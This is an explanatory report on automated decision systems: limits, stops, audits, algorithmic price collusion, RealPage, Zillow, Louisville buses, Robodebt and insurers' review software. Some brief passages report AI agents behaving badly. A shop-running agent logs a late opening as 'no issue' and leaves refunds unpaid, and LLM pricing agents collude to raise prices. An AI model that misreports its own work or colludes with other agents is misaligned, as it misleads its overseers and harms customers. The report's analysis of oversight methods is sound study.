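The insulin pump has the strongest evidence in its favour, even though its errors can kill the user. Nobody can take back a dose, but each one is small, and a new glucose reading arrives five minutes later, so the next dose can correct for a slightly wrong forecast. When an AI agent running a shop signs an illegal contract, the shop gets no comparable signal, and the agent's bank balance may even rise.

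Another problem is the lack of a default. When a pump or a cooling system stops optimising, something simple and familiar takes over. But if a company switches off an agent that runs a shop, the rent and wages are still due, and a person who may know little about the outstanding orders and promises has to step in. Much of this difference comes from design, though. An agent that could only reorder a fixed list of drinks within a weekly budget would be more like the cooling system than like Luna.

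### Limits and automatic stops

A hard limit blocks an action regardless of how good the system predicts it will be. The sushi shop could block any order above 150 trays. If a faulty forecast called for 1,170 trays at a unit cost of 2, the shop could then lose at most 300 that day instead of 2,340. A limit works best when separate software enforces it, as in Google's buildings. A limit written into a language model's instructions is weaker because the same model has to interpret and follow it.

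Limits on single actions can still allow a large total change. A rule that caps price increases at 10% a week lets a price double in eight weeks, so the shop would also need a limit on the price itself. Limits also can't cover a danger that nobody thought of, and few people would have thought to include onion contracts in a list of forbidden transactions.

An automatic stop switches the system off when a measurement crosses a threshold. A threshold that causes fewer false alarms also takes longer to detect a real change. Suppose the sushi shop, where demand averages 100 trays a day with a standard deviation of 20, suspends automatic ordering whenever it sells fewer than 60. Chance alone will trigger the stop about eight times a year. If a competitor opens and average demand falls to 80, the stop will trigger after about six days on average. Lowering the threshold to 40 cuts false alarms to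 one every two years, but the stop would then take about six weeks to trigger after the competitor opens.

The stop also has to track something that the system isn't already optimising. An alarm on the number of unanswered complaints would have gone off when refunds went unpaid, but an alarm on the bank balance would not have, because each unpaid refund left the balance higher.

### Referral and random holdouts

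Referral means that the system handles routine cases and sends the rest to a person. Google's software discards actions it is unsure about, which is possible because there are billions of others. A bank can't discard an applicant, so someone has to review the uncertain cases. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and refers 5% of them, ten-minute reviews will take more than eight hours a day in total.

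Uncertainty alone is a poor trigger for human review, because a model can be confident and wrong, as in the fertiliser example. Neither of Anthropic's two models flagged the onions as a problem. TechRepublic recommends also referring decisions based on their consequences, with human approval required for price changes, contract terms and refund refusals above a set level of risk or value. Andon Labs did something similar when its staff reviewed the dismissal. Referral works only if reviewers consider each case carefully, and the experiments on AI advice suggest that they may not always do so.

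None of these measures shows whether the system is still worth using. To find out, an organisation can keep a random holdout, a small share of cases that it continues to handle the old way. Suppose a telephone company lets software choose offers for 98,000 customers and makes no offers to another 2,000. If 10% of the first group and 12% of the second cancel, the 2-point difference is almost three times its standard error of 0.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The company loses about 40 customers in the holdout who would have stayed if they had received an offer.

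A holdout also supplies data that would be lost if everyone followed the same model, such as outcomes for cancer patients who received treatment the model advised against. But a holdout is acceptable only if the old way is reasonable for the people in it. A hospital could not switch off an insulin pump's protection against low glucose just to keep a comparison group.

### Auditing a sample

In a sampled audit, a person examines a random selection of past decisions in detail. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen decisions are all correct is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the audit has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. The total number of decisions hardly affects this probability, so a sample of 300 is enough whether the system makes 50,000 decisions a year or 50 million.

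This assumes that the auditor recognises every error. The table shows what happens otherwise, and when errors are rarer.

| Decisions that are wrong | Errors the auditor recognises | Chance of finding at least one in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | all | 95% |
| 1% | half | 78% |
| 0.1% | all | 26% |
| 0.1% | half | 14% |

If 1% of a system's decisions are wrong, an auditor who recognises only half of the errors would need to review about 600 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If an auditor who recognises every error finds none in 300 decisions, the error rate is probably below 1%, but a system that makes a million decisions a year could still get thousands of them wrong. If the same auditor finds three errors in 300 decisions, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%.

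A random sample will usually miss rare but serious errors, so an organisation can check every decision above a certain value and randomly sample the rest. Reading only the cases that led to complaints helps find faults, but it doesn't show how common they are, and people who don't know a decision was wrong won't complain.

Auditors also need records that the system did not write. In July, one of Luna's employees opened the shop 91 minutes late, and News Anyway reports that the agent logged this as "no issue". An auditor who read only the log would have counted it as a correct decision. Comparing the log with the time on the door alarm or the first sale of the day would have revealed the mistake.

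## Pricing software used by competing sellers

An auditor who samples a pricing system's decisions might find every one correct even though customers are paying too much. A seller's best price depends on what its rivals charge, so when their prices are high, a high price is a sensible recommendation. The trials at Rue La La and Zalando couldn't reveal this problem because each took place inside one company.

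Suppose there are two sushi shops on the same street. A tray costs either shop 5, and each can charge 8 or 10. If both charge 10, they sell 100 trays each, and if both charge 8, they sell 110 each. If only one charges 8, it sells 190 and the other sells 20. One shop's daily profit is then:

| | Rival charges 8 | Rival charges 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges 8 | 330 | 570 |
| Shop charges 10 | 100 | 500 |

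On any single day, the shop earns more by charging 8, whatever its rival charges. Competition should therefore push both prices down to 8, though both owners would be better off at 10. But suppose the rival responds to a price cut by charging 8 the next day. Undercutting then earns 570 on the first day and 330 on the second, for a total of 900, while charging 10 on both days earns 1,000. An auditor would therefore agree that a shop expecting this response does best to keep charging 10.

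Pricing software can lead to prices above the competitive level, which economists call "supracompetitive", in two ways. Competing sellers may buy software from the same vendor, which pools their data and recommends prices to all of them. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, compare this to a wheel, with the vendor as the hub and the sellers as the spokes. Alternatively, each seller may run its own program, and the programs learn from experience that undercutting isn't profitable.

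### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied the second route in a simulated market. Their programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a score for each price it could charge, given the prices that it and its rivals charged last time. After each round, it updates the score of the price it has just tried:

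new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score available next round)

The number α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. At first the program tries many prices at random, and later it mostly picks the price with the highest score.

The last term of the formula accounts for the later effects of a price cut, although no term refers to cooperation. With δ at 0.95, a sushi shop that earns 500 every day has a score of 10,000. If it undercuts its rival once, it earns 570 that day, 330 the next day while the rival responds, and 500 every day after that, for a score of about 9,909. If the rival never responded, the shop could earn 570 every day, for a score of 11,400. High prices therefore last only if each program has learned to respond to the other's cuts.

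The programs did learn this, consistently reaching prices above the competitive level without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other temporarily cut its own, and then both gradually raised their prices again. This pattern matters because high prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn to undercut each other. The result held when Calvano and colleagues varied costs, demand and the number of sellers.

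The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which would take centuries at one price change a day. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but its real rivals might behave differently from the simulated ones.

Language models may not need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let them set prices in simulated markets with few sellers, and the models quickly reached prices and profits above competitive levels. Concern about price wars contributed to this. Small changes to harmless-looking phrases in the instructions greatly affected prices, so an owner who rewords an instruction might raise prices unintentionally. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes such outcomes as "autonomous algorithmic collusion", meaning that nobody designed the software to collude.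 The vending-machine agents that fixed prices differ because they negotiated openly.

Sellers can also avoid competing by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to supply, and they divided the market between themselves. Similarly, if two shops both sold sushi and noodles, one could stop selling sushi and the other could stop selling noodles, leaving no shared product whose prices could be compared.

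Because researchers know the competitive price in a simulation, they can measure how far the programs' prices depart from it. Simulations can't show how often such departures happen in real markets, where new sellers arrive, customers' tastes change and people override the software.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to stations' margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price. Using margins removes the effect of changes in the wholesale price of fuel, which make all stations' prices rise and fall together.

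No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for structural breaks, which are sudden, lasting shifts in a station's pricing behaviour, such as how often it changes its prices. They counted a station as an adopter if several measures of this behaviour shifted within about four weeks of each other. Around 30% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017, when the software was spreading.

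Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could mislead, because a station might adopt it in response to a change in local competition that also affects its margin. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrument, a variable that influences whether a station adopts but shouldn't affect its margin in any other way. A national brand's decision to start using the software at most of its stations probably has little to do with a new rival in one town.

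Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. The most informative cases were places with exactly two stations. In their 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues reported:

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One of two stations adopts | none |
| Both stations adopt | +28% |

If a station keeps 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase in that margin adds just over 2 cents, or about 1.10 euros on a 50-litre tank. Drivers might not notice the increase, but it makes a large difference to the station's profit.

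The pattern is harder to explain if the software only helps each station find a better price. In that case, an adopter with no competitors should have benefited too, and so should one whose only rival did not adopt the software. Clark and Ershov, two of the study's authors, conclude that the software may have softened competition.

This is probably the best evidence from a real market, though it has gaps. Some stations counted as adopters may have changed their pricing for other reasons, and some actual adopters may have been missed because their pricing showed no clear break. Such mistakes would usually make an effect look smaller than it is. The instrument would fail if brands introduced the software together with something else that raised margins. The study also can't separate the two routes, because margins don't show whether two neighbouring stations had the same vendor or what data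 the software used.

### What the US government alleged about RealPage

More is known about how RealPage's software recommends rents to American landlords. The Department of Justice and several states sued the company in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants the following January. Their amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), quotes many internal documents, but its claims remain allegations, since RealPage settled with the department before any trial.

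According to the complaint, landlords who used RealPage's main programs, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, sent the company private data every night. These included the rent on each signed lease after discounts, its length, and the number of people who had visited or applied. The two programs covered about 3 million apartments, but RealPage also took data from other products that covered more than 16 million. A landlord without such data could usually see only the rents that rivals advertised.

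Each night, the software forecast a building's vacancies and applications, then recommended a rent for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments). If apartments were renting faster or slower than forecast, it recommended a change. It could also recommend an increase if rents at competing buildings had gone up, even when apartments were renting as forecast.

The complaint describes a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling" on the software's recommendations. Suppose rents for similar apartments nearby range from $1,800 to $2,200. The software would raise a calculated rent of $1,700 to $1,800 but leave one of $2,300 unchanged. If the two cases were equally common, the average recommendation would be $2,050, instead of $2,000 without the floor. Since the floor came from rents at other buildings, which might use the same software, it could also slow a general fall in rents.

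RealPage allegedly made recommendations easier to accept than to reject. A property manager could accept many at once, but had to write a specific business reason for each rejection, and preferring a different price did not count. The reason went to a RealPage pricing adviser, who could raise a disagreement with the manager's boss. This process was much more demanding than Kentucky's, where judges only had to give a brief reason.

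Landlords could also let the software accept its own recommendations within limits, which RealPage set by default at 3% a day and 8% a week. Under a "partial" setting with a 4% limit, if the software recommended a 5% increase, it would raise the rent by only 4%. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn the feature on with limits of 0%, so that it would have no effect at first but the advisers could suggest wider limits later.

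A landlord's prices could still reflect competitors' data even if the manager rejected every recommendation. After the manager set a rent for the floor plan, the software calculated prices for individual apartments and lease lengths. If the landlord used a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, this calculation took into account when competitors' leases would expire.

### How closely landlords followed it

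RealPage denied the accusations. It called claims against it "false and misleading" and said that landlords set their own rents and could reject its recommendations, according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *Justice Department accuses RealPage of violating antitrust laws*. After the federal suit, it accused the Justice Department of trying "to scapegoat pro-competitive technology" (PYMNTS, *Property Management Software Company RealPage Vows to Fight DOJ Lawsuit*). RealPage (2024) later said that customers had "total discretion" and regularly used that discretion.

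The complaint's own figures partly support this defence. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords accepted between 40% and 50% of recommendations from 2017 to mid-2023. The department replies that nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation and more than 85% were within 5%.

A rent within these wider bands is weak evidence that the software influenced it. A manager who rejects a 3% increase and keeps yesterday's rent is still within 5% of the recommendation. Managers might also have reached a similar rent on their own. Measuring the software's influence would require knowing what the same managers would have charged without it, and neither side's percentages provide that.

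A low acceptance rate doesn't rule out an effect on the market. If a manager who would have charged $2,000 sees a recommendation of $2,150 and settles on $2,060, the rent is $60 higher, but the decision counts as a rejection under RealPage's measure. Other landlords' software may then treat the higher rent as a market rent.

### The settlements

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms that RealPage accepted in November 2025. Several respond directly to the alleged practices:

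| Alleged practice | Main settlement term |
|---|---|
| Using rivals' private data to calculate rents | No such data in the calculation, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models on rivals' recent leases | Only data at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| A hard floor and a soft ceiling | The same percentage of leeway below the floor as above the ceiling, set by the landlord |
| Discouraging rejections | No obstacle to rejecting a rent, and no incentive to accept one |
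| Default limits for automatic acceptance | Limits that each landlord must set individually |

A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can inspect the software's code. The settlement lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four. It includes no fine, according to Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims*, and no admission of wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

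In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked how limits on data would stop RealPage from recommending rents above the market level. This is a reasonable concern, since the programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulation kept prices high without any private data. The government told the court that the settlement fully resolved the problem, according to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026). A judge had approved the settlement by 19 May, Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026).

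Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states is still suing RealPage and has asked the court to reject the company's argument that the federal settlement disposes of their case. Four of the six landlords have also made agreements with the Justice Department. The latest was Willow Bridge in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*.

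Renters brought a separate class action in Tennessee. On 15 October 2026, a judge approved settlements under which 41 property companies will pay $359,925,000. The court dismissed the lawsuit only for the defendants that had settled, although Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes the lawsuit as settled. RealPage isn't among those defendants and the case against it continues, according to Realtid's Swedish news report *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*.

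The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and their payment doesn't measure how much renters lost. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, says the agreements avoid the risk and cost of further litigation. The payment comes to about $120 for each of the 3 million apartments in the complaint, covering seven years, before any legal fees.

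### Did rents rise because of the software?

Higher rents in buildings that use pricing software don't prove coordination. Suppose demand rises steadily over a year. A manager who reviews rents every January will charge too little by the summer, while software that updates them daily will keep up. In July, the building with the software will be more expensive even if its owner competes as hard as ever. When demand falls, the same building should be cheaper.

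Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that between 2005 and 2019, American apartment buildings with pricing software raised rents more than others when the market was strong and lowered them more when it was weak. This supports the view that the software mainly makes rents respond faster to demand. But they also found signs of coordination where many buildings had adopted the software, and estimated that the coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. The White House Council of Economic Advisers used their work in December 2024 to estimate a higher average of $70 a month.

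Both figures depend on an economic model of what landlords would have charged if they had competed independently. Nobody observes those rents, and if the model understates demand growth, it will overstate how much of the increase came from coordination. The complaint's claim that the software helped landlords outperform competitors by 2–7% can't replace these estimates, because it comes from RealPage's sales pitch and compares landlords with one another.

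The complaint also alleges that landlords coordinated directly. It describes executives at rival companies sharing planned rent increases by email and telephone, and says that one company raised its limit on renewal increases after learning what another had achieved. If these companies also used RealPage, rent data alone couldn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of these exchanges.

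Price data can support a causal claim when something unrelated to local demand determines who adopts the software, as Assad and colleagues assumed was true of brands' decisions. Researchers can also study sellers without rivals and periods of falling demand, where faster pricing and weaker competition should have different effects. Even then, the data can show that prices rose but not whether the sellers had an agreement, which the main US law against price-fixing requires for a violation. Investigators need contracts, messages and the software itself to establish that. They could also run the software with and without rivals' data and compare the recommended rents, which would isolate the effect of the data on recommendations, though not on what landlords finally charged.

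### State laws on shared algorithms

New York and California passed laws in 2025 that directly address pricing algorithms. New York's took effect in December 2025 and applies only to rental housing. It targets software that recommends rental terms using rents or similar information collected from several landlords, and it covers landlords who knowingly or recklessly follow those recommendations. Unlike the federal settlement, it applies whether or not the information is private. RealPage challenged the law in court in November 2025, arguing that it restricts free speech.

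California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more parties, that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. Sellers may still use one, but not as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The law also forbids anyone to coerce another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. Requiring a business to give a written reason each time it rejects a recommendation might lead to a dispute over what counts as coercion.

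These laws mainly address pricing software from a shared vendor. Two sushi shops that each wrote their own program and reached a price of 10 by watching each other would probably fall outside both laws. It is less clear whether the laws would apply if each owner gave the same commercial language model the other's menu and asked it what to charge.

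## Failures documented by inquiries, regulators and courts

RealPage settled the federal case before a trial could test the government's allegations. Other failures are better documented because auditors interviewed staff, a company had to report its losses to investors, or a court ruled on the law. These records often mix established facts with accusations, so the source of each finding matters.

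### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It made owners a cash offer, did some repairs and tried to resell each house within months. The offers started from a software estimate of the house's value, and staff could check and adjust them. Zillow wanted to profit on resale, but it also wanted the business to grow quickly.

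Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It then reduced the stated value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on houses it had yet to buy, presumably at prices it had already agreed to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering investors about 7,000 houses for roughly $2.8 billion, or an average of $400,000 each. The write-down was equal to about $31,000 for each house bought that quarter, or around 8% of that average asking price. Zillow closed its house-buying business in November and cut a quarter of its workforce.

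A buyer can lose money this way even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose every house in a town is worth $400,000, and a company offers whatever its software estimates. The estimates average $400,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000. Owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers of at least $400,000. They turn down the half of the offers that are too low, so the company buys only the houses it overvalues, paying an average of $16,000 too much for each. This is the winner's curse again, except that the sellers select which offers become purchases.

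| What the company offers | Owners who accept | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Its estimate | 50% | $16,000 |
| Its estimate minus $20,000 | 16% | $10,500 |
| Its estimate, when all estimates are $12,000 too high | 73% | $21,200 |

Real owners may accept less in return for a quick sale, which leaves some room for profit. But cutting every offer loses most of the purchases, so a company that wants to grow will be reluctant to do so. In the last row, the company expects prices across the town to rise by $12,000 more than they do, so it buys many more houses and each one is a worse deal. Buying thousands of houses averages out the errors on individual houses, but not an error they all share.

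Zillow's explanation changed within weeks. When it stopped signing new contracts in October, it blamed a backlog of renovations and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). In November its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that Zillow found it too hard to forecast prices six months or more ahead, and that the business needed too much capital. These explanations are compatible, because slower repairs delay sales, and Zillow then has to forecast prices further ahead.

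Shareholders who sued Zillow in Seattle allege that its managers raised offers above the software's figures in 2021 to buy more houses, and limited the pricing staff's ability to correct them. If so, managers accelerated purchases they had the power to stop. In 2022 the judge let the case continue, finding only that the claims were detailed enough to pursue. The losses are well established because Zillow reported them, but there is no public finding on how much of them the software caused.

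### School buses in Louisville

On 9 August 2023, the first day of the school year, the public school district in Louisville, Kentucky, switched to bus routes that the company AlphaRoute had designed with optimisation software. Some students didn't get home until nearly 10 p.m., according to WDRB, a local television station. The district, which has about 93,000 students, commissioned an independent audit from Prismatic Services. The audit, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, draws on 101 interviews, visits to 32 schools and the buses' GPS records.

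The district was short of drivers. It gave AlphaRoute the objective to "increase overall efficiency in order to improve student experience", with later starts for older students, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's reply began with "reduce bus count" and mentioned start times, but not crowding or ride length. A program can easily minimise the number of buses, but it can't optimise student experience until somebody decides how to measure it.

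AlphaRoute's plan did well by its own measure, needing 567 buses where the district had run 770 routes in 2021–22. But 22 middle and high schools kept their 7:40 start, although Prismatic Services found several that could probably have swapped times with nearby elementary schools. The buses also drove 45% farther in December 2023 than in December 2022, partly because many now followed different routes in the morning and afternoon.

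To use fewer buses, the plan staggered school start times so that one bus could serve several schools. Most schools started at 7:40, 8:40 or 9:40, and 33 started at six other times. Drivers had usually made two runs each morning, but most now had to make three. A delay on the first run therefore made the bus late for all three schools.

Whether a bus could keep to this schedule depended on a few small assumptions. AlphaRoute asked the district for them in a spreadsheet, then noted figures of its own next to several of the answers:

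| Assumption | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds for each stop | "60?" | 30 |
| Extra seconds for each student getting on or off | "10?" | 5 |
| Minutes between a bus's arrival and the opening bell | "15-20?" | 5 |
| Minutes between a bus's arrival and dismissal | ideally 15–20 | 0 |

The district wrote the question marks, and Prismatic Services took them as a sign that the district's representative didn't know the real figures. A bus that picks up 45 students at 15 stops would stand still for 22.5 minutes by the district's figures and just over 11 by AlphaRoute's. If the district's guesses were right, the bus would fall about 11 minutes behind on every run and be more than half an hour late by the end of the third.

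The GPS records from 9 August fit this pattern. At schools starting at 7:40, 45% of recorded arrivals were after the bell, compared with 74% at schools starting at 8:40 and 82% at schools starting at 9:40. In the afternoon, 57% were after dismissal, and 16% were more than 45 minutes late. The exact figures are uncertain because the district hadn't set up the GPS software properly and a bus near a school may have counted as arriving there.

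AlphaRoute also applied one constraint much more loosely than some of the staff had intended. They believed they had said that a bus could arrive 40 minutes before the opening bell or 40 minutes after dismissal only in exceptional cases. AlphaRoute treated these times as generally acceptable, so its plan scheduled some students to wait at school.

AlphaRoute also planned without data on how many students took the bus. The district gave it a list of everyone entitled to a seat, which makes buses look fuller than they are. Another district assigns up to 150 high-school students to a single bus because its records show that only a fraction of them ever ride. AlphaRoute's plan left out most of the students at two schools and gave no stops to about 1,500 students who had permission to stay at their old schools. Some of its stops required children to cross large roads without a crosswalk.

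Few of the people who could have caught these problems had the information in time. The district largely excluded its transportation department from the planning. The managers who dealt with AlphaRoute received proposed start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road, but not how long each route would take. They had expected the first routes in March, but AlphaRoute delivered them in July. According to the audit, the final version arrived on 17 July, just over three weeks before school started. Principals quickly noticed that many runs were too long. Several days before classes began, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. The district went ahead anyway, while its route coordinators worked 35 days in a row to repair the plan, largely by hand.

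AlphaRoute blamed the repairs, saying that staff had added 5,000 stops to its plan without updating the travel times. The number of stops did rise from 33,363 to 38,389. But Prismatic Services estimated how many new stops the district needed to fix gaps in the original plan, such as students without stops. Its estimates total 5,018, which would account for almost all of the increase. The estimates are rough, though, and neither AlphaRoute nor the district could say exactly why staff had added each stop.

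AlphaRoute's chief executive called some of the audit's findings untrue (Louisville Public Media, 2024). District managers agreed with nearly all of the audit's recommendations but objected to how the lead auditor had presented them. A state review published in June 2026 looked at the district's management more broadly, and the state auditor criticised a lack of communication and goal setting at the highest levels (Kentucky Auditor's office, *Auditor Ball Releases JCPS Special Examination Outlining a Roadmap for the Future*, 2026).

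### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments, applied one fixed rule to everybody and did not optimise anything. It is relevant here because the government removed the human checks on that rule and left people to prove it wrong.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each two-week period, but the tax office's records showed annual income. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every period, which is accurate only for people whose income never changes.

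Suppose someone earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year and is out of work for the other half. While out of work, she correctly reports no income and receives 600 a fortnight in benefits. Under a simplified version of the rules, that payment would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above 100. The software averages her income over the year to 1,000 a fortnight, so it calculates that she should have received only 150. Over the 13 fortnights she was out of work, it calculates a debt of 5,850, although she owes nothing.

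People claim benefits mostly when they earn less than usual, so an annual average tends to overstate their income in the fortnights they claim for. These errors therefore don't cancel out across the population.

Before Robodebt, officials investigated such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under the scheme, the government asked people to explain the difference, sometimes years later. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their old payslips, the government used the average to calculate a debt. Without the manual checks, the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

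In 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, but it applied the rulings only to the people in those cases and kept using averaging for everyone else. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. It called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and linked it to at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

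The government settled a class action in 2020 by agreeing to refund more than A$720 million, drop another A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation to 400,000 people, or about A$280 each. The victims reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. TRT World puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

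Legal reform has moved more slowly than compensation. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government, under which the public would get plain explanations, independent experts could examine the rules and a body would audit the decisions. The government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023 and began consulting on a framework a year later.

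### Sign-offs at Cigna and targets at UnitedHealth

Robodebt worked largely without human review. In American health insurance, the dispute is more often about whether human reviewers actually examine the claims. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, citing internal documents and former employees, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

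According to their report, software compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. If there was no match, the claim went into a batch that a doctor could sign without opening the patient's file. This was also a fixed rule. Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, enough to keep about 75 doctors busy full-time for those two months.

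Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software only sorts claims by their codes and doesn't use artificial intelligence. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. But the patient may still have to pay the bill. Customers sued in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to continue. No court has ruled on whether the reviews were as brief as the reporters say.

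The allegations against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concern a program called nH Predict, which uses records of similar patients to predict how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay.

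A prediction of this kind does not show when a particular patient should leave. If similar patients stayed for a median of 20 days, half stayed longer, presumably often for good reasons. An insurer that treats 20 days as a target will tend to stop paying too early for patients like these. Their shortened stays will then make the prediction look accurate, just as withholding treatment made the pessimistic cancer predictions come true.

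UnitedHealth says that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care and doesn't decide what the company covers. Patients' families sued in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims but let two continue. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts by letting software do work that the company had promised clinicians would do.

The families also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal refusals, and that 90% of the appealed refusals are reversed. If both figures are right, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 refusals and win 18. Those 20 patients would probably have unusually strong cases, and nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 would have won, so the figures don't show that 90% of all refusals are wrong.

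A US Senate subcommittee published firmer figures in October 2024. Using data from UnitedHealth, it found that the company had refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The figures don't show how much of the increase, if any, was due to nH Predict.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has traditionally paid for most treatments without requiring permission in advance. On 1 January 2026, it began requiring permission for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), runs until the end of 2031.

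The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, hired six companies to review the requests using AI. Hanson (2026) explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a clinician must review every refusal, but that the companies receive a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

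CMS doesn't believe that this encourages refusals. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the agency says that companies have an incentive to get each decision right the first time, and that it can cut their payments or remove them from the programme. But records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained through a lawsuit show that poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. A company that took the full 10% cut would still earn more if its lower standards let it refuse at least 12% more requests of the same value and those refusals stood. The threat of removal is therefore probably the stronger deterrent, if the companies believe that CMS would carry it out.

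CMS requires a decision within three days of a request. In February, early in the WISeR programme, it told Genzeon, the contractor for New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting decision letters, some for as long as 23 days. It told Zyter, the contractor for Arizona, that no decision letters had gone out. In March it questioned the pattern of refusals at Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems that it said hadn't affected its clinical reviews. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, an article in a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, reports that CMS ordered Virtix in June to submit a plan for correcting its delays.

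A month before the launch in Ohio, the company Innovaccer warned CMS that it hadn't fully tested its software and would have to approve every request automatically until it had. CMS didn't postpone the launch. Automatic approvals don't deny anyone treatment, but doctors in Ohio still reported waiting weeks for an answer.

Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Some patients may have received approval later, after their doctors appealed or sent more documents. In Texas, about 62% of requests succeeded on the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. The company there, Cohere Health, says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care.

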